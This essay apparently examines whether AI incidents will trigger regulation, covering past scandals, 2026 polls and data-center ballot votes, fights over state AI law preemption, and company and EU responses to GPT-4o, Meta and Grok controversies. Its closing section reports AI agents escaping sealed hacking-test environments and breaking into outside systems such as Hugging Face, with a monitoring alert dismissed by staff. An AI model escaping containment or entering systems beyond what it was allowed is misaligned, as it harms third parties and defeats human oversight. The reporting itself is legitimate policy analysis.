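A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help would easily be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and a careful attacker could split the work between several models and accounts. Backlash is also doubtful because governments would want AI to help find a vaccine, and coping with the disease could take up all their attention while AI development continued.

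Military uses of AI are also poor candidates for outrage that leads to regulation, but for a different reason. The American armed forces have adopted AI for targeting step by step and partly in secret, so there may never be a shocking moment. A country that sees AI make its army more effective will probably want more of it. Ukraine's army credits robots with saving soldiers' lives. A sudden improvement in drone software could alarm generals, but they might respond by buying it. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would be much more shocking, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the AI.

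A cyberattack on power or water supplies seems more likely to lead to regulation. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by its speed, and a long disruption is hard to ignore. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack had cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. But people already expect cyberattacks, and AI companies can argue that the best defence is better AI.

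The writers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments shouldn't wait for one.

The verdicts on individual events are mostly persuasive, but the standard is very demanding. If an event had a 70% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all of them only about 6% of the time. In practice the conditions are probably related, because a shocking event is also more likely to produce backlash. The paper also counts a modest reform as a failure unless it leads to something stronger, although it accepts that several imperfect steps might eventually add up.

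Past scandals also don't suggest that every condition is necessary. The Dutch childcare scandal came out over several years, and people blamed the law and the officials at least as much as the software, but it still brought down a government. Robodebt led to a royal commission more than five years after newspapers first exposed it. Suddenness seems to affect how quickly officials give way more than whether they do, but a slow response may come too late if time is short.

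### Whether people have to understand the danger first

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the hope for warning shots is a fantasy. One of them imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital reports a power cut and another blames a faulty update. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators establish the cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another theory. On this view, an event persuades only those who already know what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain that beforehand.

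Another critic adds that calling an event a warning shot already draws a conclusion about it. A near miss can be read as evidence that a system is dangerous or that its safeguards worked, and people tend to pick the reading they prefer. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* suggests that this tendency is getting worse because political groups now get their information from such different sources.

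The older cases only partly support the argument. In Pittsburgh, students already had evidence on predictive policing before the 2020 protests, and it helped them. But England's pupils didn't need a campaign to teach them about statistical models. Prior explanation probably matters most when the harm is hard to trace, as in the hospital story.

This argument is also in some tension with the MIRI framework, in which a warning shot has to be unexpected. If campaigners spend years describing an AI-assisted attack on the water supply, the attack may not surprise people when it comes. Perhaps people need to know what an event would mean without expecting it to happen soon, which is difficult to arrange.

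Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a halt, raise a further problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, argues that a superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive. Any disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would therefore come from a weaker AI, and companies could blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares are both at MIRI, so their argument is not independent support for the framework.

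They also point to Covid-19. Many scientists thought a laboratory leak was at least possible, but governments still didn't impose a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The example is fair, although the dispute over the virus's origin gave governments an excuse not to act that they wouldn't have after a clearly identified AI accident.

A more hopeful view is that small accidents are useful mainly to engineers. Investigators study each plane crash in detail, and flying has become very safe without needing public outrage. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that this works only when engineers understand the machine. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring and change the design. AI developers more often retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding its cause.

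### Whether leaders would act without a disaster

Some people think governments may not need a disaster before they act on AI. Politicians could be slow to respond to oil spills or welfare debts because their own lives weren't at stake, but an AI that could kill everybody would kill them too. Once politicians believe this, the argument goes, they will treat AI like the threat of war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

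The nuclear example seems to point the other way. Governments that understood the danger early responded by building the bomb, and the disarmament talks failed. A leader can believe that AI is dangerous and conclude that it would be even more dangerous in a rival's hands. The argument also depends on leaders accepting a risk that many people find abstract, and warning shots were supposed to help them accept it.

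Still, it draws attention to elites, who can matter more than public anger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government invaded Iraq, which had played no part in them. Some officials had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government for years, and the attacks gave them their chance. If Anyone Builds It takes this as a precedent for a minor AI disaster leading to a ban on superintelligence. The invasion is also a warning, because it rested on false beliefs about Iraqi weapons and went very badly. A faction that wins an argument in a crisis may have the wrong policy, or may not know how to carry out the right one.

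One way to reduce that risk, which *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests, is to ask politicians and military leaders to agree in advance which events would count as a tipping point. A government might, for instance, commit to suspending a model if tests showed it copying itself to outside computers. Leaders could break that commitment, but they would find it harder to say that nothing important had happened. Without such a commitment, people can argue indefinitely about whether an event such as the 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was a tipping point.

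### What it took to get a treaty

National rules may not be enough, because a company or government elsewhere can continue doing what they restrict. One comparison of past crises found that they led to international agreements more readily when both sides trusted the same institution, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests aligned, and a solution was ready.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 had most of these. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and Swedish workers detected it before the Soviet government admitted anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and its members included countries from both Cold War blocs. Within five months, countries agreed on two conventions. Three Mile Island had led to no conventions, since the harm stayed in one country and Americans could change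 their own rules.

Protecting the ozone layer is the most successful example. Scientists suggested in 1974 that common industrial chemicals were destroying it, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Covid-19 did far more immediate damage, but the pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States.

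These are only a few cases, and the necessary conditions are easy to find once we know how each one ended. The Chernobyl conventions were also fairly modest. They require governments to report accidents and they provide for assistance, but they don't let anyone close a reactor. The nearest AI equivalent would be a duty to tell other countries about a serious incident, which seems much more achievable than an agreed halt.

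Frontier AI currently does badly on most of the five conditions. No international body has both technical expertise and the trust of the United States and China, and it may be hard to separate an AI system's role in an accident from what its users did. AI companies also have no substitute they could profitably sell instead.

### Automated decisions and frontier AI, point by point

In these theories, AI is one more policy problem. The revolts against automated decision systems look like closer precedents because they were about software, but they differ from a possible revolt over frontier AI in several ways that affected how they turned out.

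| | Automated decision systems | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Identifiable people with a grade, a debt or a lost benefit | Identifiable for some harms, but not for a future catastrophe |
| Who is responsible | Usually a minister or agency head | Company executives, with several governments holding partial powers |
| Fallback | Often an older procedure or human staff | An older model, or doing without |
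| Reversibility | Officials can restore grades and refund money | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded |
| Who develops it | Agencies and their contractors | Private companies whose business depends on it |
| Rivalry between states | Little | Strong, especially between the United States and China |

Victims matter because they start the complaint and other people can sympathise with them. Some harms from frontier AI have identifiable victims, such as someone whose medical records criminals stole with an AI agent's help. The risk of losing control of AI has none so far, so protesters have to speak for everyone, including many people who don't feel threatened.

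Outrage is also more likely to get results when people can blame one person. England's pupils directed their anger at Gavin Williamson, who could do something about it. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, people could blame the developer, the criminals, the hospital's security staff or the regulator, and each could blame the others. But a chief executive can withdraw a product without a parliament's approval, and the Tessa chatbot was withdrawn quickly.

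Frontier AI has better fallbacks now than it may have later. A company can return to last year's model, and most offices could still manage without AI. But fallbacks can decay while people rely on the software, as Arkansas's human assessments did. Some researchers therefore want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work, before they need it.

No reversal is complete, since a refund doesn't undo years of stress, but officials could at least stop Robodebt from producing new debts. They have less control over an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy and go on using it. A ban would then affect later versions and law-abiding users.

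Whether a system was developed privately seems to matter less than how much its owner would lose by giving it up. Private contractors also built or supplied many of the automated systems, and they sometimes outlasted the scandal, as PredPol did under another name. An agency that drops a scoring tool still has its budget, but a frontier AI company that stops selling its models may not survive.

Rivalry is the biggest difference. When Scotland abandoned its calculated grades, England came under more pressure to do the same. If one country stopped developing frontier AI, its rival might see a chance to get ahead and become less willing to stop.

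### How far the pattern might carry over

The best argument that the pattern will carry over to frontier AI is that it never depended much on the technology. People reacted to a lower grade or a false debt, and they will do the same when a frontier model is involved. If welfare offices or insurers use these models in their decisions, the older cases apply almost directly. One failure would probably damage trust in other companies' models as well, since Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise from one algorithm to another. Protesters can also choose a local target, such as a planned data center. Its neighbours know they will be affected, the council can refuse permission, and not building it is an easy fallback. In these respects, the data center votes of 2025 and 2026 somewhat resemble the Boston case.

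Many small revolts could lead to oversight of the most powerful models, even if none of them was about catastrophe. Politicians would get used to refusing AI companies, and they would have drafts from earlier disputes ready to adapt when they had the chance to act.

The best argument against this view starts from the same cases. Officials gave way quickly when they had little to lose, and they would lose far more by stopping frontier AI than they did in any of those reversals. Few of the reforms that followed gave anyone the power to stop a system, so even a successful revolt might leave the most dangerous models running, though better documented. Every one of those governments also had time to correct itself after the harm was done, but if the worst fears about AI are right, governments may not get that chance.

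The first argument looks stronger for the everyday use of AI on people, and the second for catastrophic risk. But the second depends on today's costs and rivalries staying fixed, and these can change. DuPont went from opposing limits on ozone-depleting chemicals to supporting them once it had something else to sell. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Chernobyl conventions while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

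## Polls, protests and votes against AI in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. President Trump rejected the idea. In polls, most Americans said AI was moving too fast, and protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September. On 3 November, voters in dozens of towns voted against data centers, which house the computers that AI companies use to train and run their models.

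### What Americans told pollsters

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from that year.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59%: use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 55%: companies should stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
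| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 77%: companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64%: AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71%: AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same choice roughly a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap. CBS asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered a halt or slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason for the delay and an end point. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll.

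In all five polls, despite their different wording, no more than 8% of people wanted AI to move faster. The polls are less useful for showing a trend, because only the Fox poll was taken before the summer's incidents, and its question was about the use of AI rather than its development.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In poorer countries, surveys like this often reach mainly urban people with internet access, so the real contrast may be smaller. If the contrast is real, a global AI slowdown would need the cooperation of some governments that face less pressure at home to agree to one.

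People can also dislike AI without caring much about it. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, cites a poll in which 26% of American voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, but notes that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the country's most important problems.

### The data center votes

Opposition to data centers began to affect elections before the midterms. In Georgia in 2025, anger about electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on the commission that regulates utilities. On 7 April 2026, Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb where Oracle and OpenAI are building a US$15 billion campus, held the country's first referendum against data centers. Voters chose by about two to one to restrict future projects, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026).

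On the same day, voters in Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 people, voted out all four council members running for re-election. The council had approved a US$6 billion data center, according to E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*.

In July, New York became the first state to pause construction of new large data centers statewide, for up to a year. The legislature had passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own instead, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* says the pause gives officials time to write guidelines that protect residents and the environment.

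On 3 November, 41 local measures in ten states concerned data centers, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks the results down by type. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers:

- 5 full bans
- 12 partial bans, such as bans on large sites only
- 3 six-month moratoriums
- 7 others, including zoning rules and requirements to hold a public vote on big projects

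Opponents also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centers, four of which would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Because opponents won whether they needed a yes or a no vote, it is unlikely that people were just approving or rejecting whatever was on the ballot. But nine of the 40 results were only advisory, and 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio.

These towns weren't a random sample either, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when somebody nearby is already upset or a developer wants to build. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond these towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

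The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews for large developments, 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, warned against treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. The measure would not have affected the data center that the city had already approved.

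The industry also won the next vote. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let their city issue up to US$55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Under the plan, the city would lease the project to the developer's companies, which would make agreed payments in place of taxes. The vote covered only the financing, not whether to build, and a crane was already on the site. Local officials had supported the project since 2022, and the opposition was more muted than in Little Rock, according to the Mountain Home Observer.

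*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists 46 results against data centers and one in favour. Including Clarksville's two later measures, 46 of 49 results had gone against data centers by 5 December. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on 15 December.

### What the neighbours object to

A data center isn't an automated decision system. It doesn't grade anyone or cut anyone's benefits. Many of the people voting had no data center near them yet, and most of their complaints would apply to any very large, noisy factory.

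Electricity is probably the most important concern. A big data center can use as much power as a city, and residents fear that the utility will charge them for the new power stations and lines. In November, Georgia's Democrats won a third seat on the utility commission and took control of it for the first time since 1996. Residents elsewhere worry about water for cooling, the loss of farmland, and noise from fans and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also mentions pollution, which Black environmental organisers have been fighting for years.

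Tax breaks make all of this harder to accept. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, and the campaign group Good Jobs First puts the projected cost at nearly US$3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an El Paso organiser who said rural people saw the same politicians closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers".

Data centers also bring construction work, investment and property tax, so a town with few other prospects may reasonably want them. But once running, a data center employs few people for its size, so neighbours see the drawbacks every day and may never meet anyone who works there.

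Some of the anger is about AI itself. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether companies would use them to collect more personal information. When told that data centers run Netflix and satellite navigation, people answered that those already worked fine. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, thought voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one particular thing AI had done. Both spoke at a *Newsweek* event on 10 November, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

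It's hard to know how much this unease adds. A person who fears for their job and dislikes the noise will probably mention the noise at a planning meeting, because the council can do something about it.

### Why so few people voted on AI

Buchanan also reported a post-election poll in which only 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Yet when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

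These answers are compatible, because someone can want stricter rules for AI and still choose a senator based on the cost of groceries. To answer the first question, people have to weigh AI against prices, immigration and every other issue, while they can answer the second without giving up anything.

The 1% figure may also understate how much data centers mattered. A voter whose electricity bill has doubled may blame a data center and still tell a pollster that the cost of living drove their vote. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, campaigned on that connection. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger at data centers helped Democrats win. It may have, but Democrats also gained at least 262 state legislative seats that day, and such a broad victory must have had other causes.

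Unlike either polling question, a local ballot measure is only about the data center, so people can vote against the center even if they care more about other issues. The 40 victories show wide opposition, but not that most of those voters felt strongly. Festus is better evidence of strong feeling, because people there voted out council members whose other decisions they may have liked.

A simple calculation shows why strong feeling matters to politicians. Let s be the share of voters who choose a candidate because of AI, and p the share of those who want tougher rules. If these voters would otherwise have split evenly, the issue changes the gap between the candidates by

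s(2p − 1)

If 1% of voters choose a candidate based on AI policy and 80% of them favour tougher rules, the candidate who favours those rules gains a net 0.6 percentage points, which only matters in a very close race. In a town where 30% of voters choose candidates based on a planned data center, the same 80% split produces a gain of 18 points, which few council members could overcome.

National opinion can be broad but weakly held while opposition in a few towns is intense, and the local opposition has most visibly moved politicians. According to Mamo, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo said he had not seen the governors' own polling and was inferring their motives. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position did not guarantee a win. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had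 both called for a pause on data center construction.

Broad public opinion seems to matter more when politicians are considering helping the industry, because it makes that help embarrassing even if few people would change their vote over it. The best evidence is a long fight in Congress.

### The fight over state AI laws

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, and their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. AI companies complain that they may have to follow 50 sets of rules, and some want a federal law to override the state laws, which is called preemption. Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace those laws.

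In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar ban to federal money for broadband. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child-safety campaigners objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the ban was clearly going to lose. Public revolt played little part, since few people had heard of the proposal. State officials who opposed the ban mostly wanted to protect their own powers and the laws they had already passed.

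Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed as well, Trump used an executive order in December to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many of the states' rules.

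The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

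By early December, Trahan had revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, as the two other main proposals in Congress would also do. We can't tell how much of that change was due to the election, because Trahan's own party had already rejected the June version. The administration is still trying to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 and was still doing so at the end of November.

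Congress has therefore repeatedly declined to take away the states' power to regulate AI. This helps people who want frontier AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois can keep theirs. But blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and the coalition that blocked preemption included people who agree on little else about AI.

### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. They and their executives gave more than US$180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The donors copied the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 against politicians who wanted to regulate it.

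AI super PACs spent US$79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The money was split between two sides. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

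Over a quarter of that went into one Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than US$8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about US$15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future showed that it could help defeat a candidate but didn't get a friendlier one.

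After that, the super PACs became cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent US$4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

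White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that in competitive races, most of the money from the crypto and AI industries went to losers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But these losses don't establish that AI money hurts a candidate, because about two-thirds of the US$250 million in White's comparison came from crypto. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the side that wants more regulation, but 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans generally.

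The money may still have discouraged state legislators from proposing AI rules, an effect that election results don't show. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the aim of the groups backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write a bill like the RAISE Act, and the public wouldn't know that one had been considered.

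### From buildings to models

The data center votes are the closest the public has come to a revolt over AI, but the measures limited electricity, land, water and tax breaks, and none required anyone to test a model. A company that pays for its own power station, recycles its cooling water and gives up its tax exemption has addressed most of the neighbours' complaints, and it can then train any model it likes at the site. New York's pause also leaves out model testing, since officials are to spend the year on rules about how data centers affect residents and the environment.

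The coalition could also shrink when the subject moves from data centers to the pace of AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, sees little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes on data centers. The parties differ more on the pace of AI. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. A Republican farmer who opposes a data center on the next field may have no interest in federal licences for software.

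Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on data center construction until strong AI regulations are in place. This would pressure AI companies to accept regulation, because they need new data centers to keep making their models bigger. Local bans could also slow AI development a little, but a company that can't build in one Ohio town can try the next county or another country, and the delay would not make the eventual model safer.

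Polls offer better evidence that opposition to data centers is connected to demand for AI regulation. People told Buchanan's firm that they wanted a crackdown on AI companies as well as data centers, and the Quinnipiac answers were about safety rather than electricity. Persily thinks wider fears about AI affect how people see data centers. A legislator who won by attacking data centers has a reason to stay on the subject, and pre-deployment testing costs the state much less than replacing the tax revenue from a cancelled project.

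McGuire expects the connection to come from AI itself and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire argues that the best models' capabilities have been doubling about every four months and that the resulting job losses will make the subject personal. Eight more doublings would make those capabilities roughly 250 times greater by the election. That may happen, but a 250-fold gain on a technical measure might not cause 250 times as much disruption. The forecast also depends on whom people blame. Someone who loses a job to software may demand retraining or a tax on the company without caring any more than before whether anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

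For now, anger at data centres looks more likely to help oversight of AI models indirectly than directly. It has shown politicians that they can oppose AI companies and win, and has made doing those companies favours riskier. But voters haven't asked for any particular rule on models, and politicians may be able to satisfy many voters with cheaper electricity.

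## How companies and governments reacted to frontier AI incidents

In 2025 and 2026, AI models themselves upset people, as did the data centers put to a vote. If the older cases are a good guide, we would expect companies and governments to have given way within days when the harm was visible to many people and they had little to lose by reversing course, and to have held out when they had a lot to lose.

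### A missing chatbot and borrowed faces

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which the writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that all paying customers soon had it again by default, and that Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

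These users wanted more access to an AI model, so their revolt doesn't count as a demand for oversight. It is still a fair test of how quickly a company can respond to users. The angriest users were paying customers who could cancel, and OpenAI only had to switch an existing model back on.

The concession lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which was short notice given the earlier promise of "plenty of notice". It said that newer models now had more of GPT-4o's warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate users' attachment, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still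 build on the model (OpenAI, 2026).

Meta backed down just as quickly in July 2026. On Tuesday 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into AI-generated pictures by tagging the account. The feature was on by default, so anyone who objected had to opt out. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes complaints from privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to turn the feature off, and on Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to do the same.

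Meta withdrew the feature on Friday, saying it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). It kept the image generator, which it was preparing to offer to advertisers, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*. Meta lost little by giving up one feature, especially as few people could have come to depend on it in three days.

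Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people. Both reversals fit this pattern, but neither led to a rule, so another company could still launch the same tagging feature, and Meta could bring its own back under a different name.

### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X discovered that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok would edit photos of women to undress them or put them in bikinis. Some of the photos were of children. Grok posted many of the edited photos publicly, so the victims, their friends and reporters could see them.

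Governments first used powers they already had. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. X had first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, which made critics angrier because it seemed to turn abuse into a paid service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

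The EU also wrote a new rule, which it added to amendments already under way. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mostly to make it easier for companies to follow. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked to add a ban on "nudifier" systems. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the amendments on 7 May, following what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls "global outrage" over Grok. The amendments became law on 27 July (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock*). The ban applied from 2 December (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), about eleven months after the scandal began.

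Eleven months is quick for the EU, where the AI Act took more than three years to become law after it was proposed. Kingdon's idea of a policy window explains much of the difference, because the ban needed only a few paragraphs in a bill that legislators were already considering. If the scandal had broken in August 2026, supporters of a ban would have had to start a new bill or wait for the next one.

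The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is not limited to apps built for that purpose. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell an AI system in the EU for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, or sell one that lacks reasonable safety measures against such use. A ban on purpose-built apps alone would have missed Grok, the general chatbot that caused the scandal. Regulators and courts will have to decide which safety measures are reasonable, and none had had time to do so by early December.

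### What the same law postponed

The amendments also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that Parliament had proposed both dates in March, in the same set of amendments as the ban.

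The law made in response to the outrage over Grok also delayed protections for a group of systems by 16 months. These systems include software that grades students or helps decide who gets a benefit, and the protections are meant to prevent failures like the ones that ruined Dutch parents.

One practical argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who steered it through Parliament, argued that it gave companies legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure.

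McNamara defended the ban in very different terms, saying that nudification apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). High-risk systems affect real people too. The companies that would have had to comply with the rules on those systems knew the rules would affect them, but someone whom a benefits model will wrongly flag in early 2027 doesn't know it yet and so had no reason to lobby an MEP in spring 2026.

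Some AI Act requirements were not delayed. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### AI models that entered outside systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during safety work. AI companies test how well their models can hack, usually with the normal safeguards off and in a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed. In several of these tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' systems. At Anthropic and Meta, someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped on their own (Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)).

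Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was a victim and the first to report publicly. On 16 July, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI, which learned of the breach about a week after it happened, realized on 20 July that the agent was its own and admitted it the next day (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

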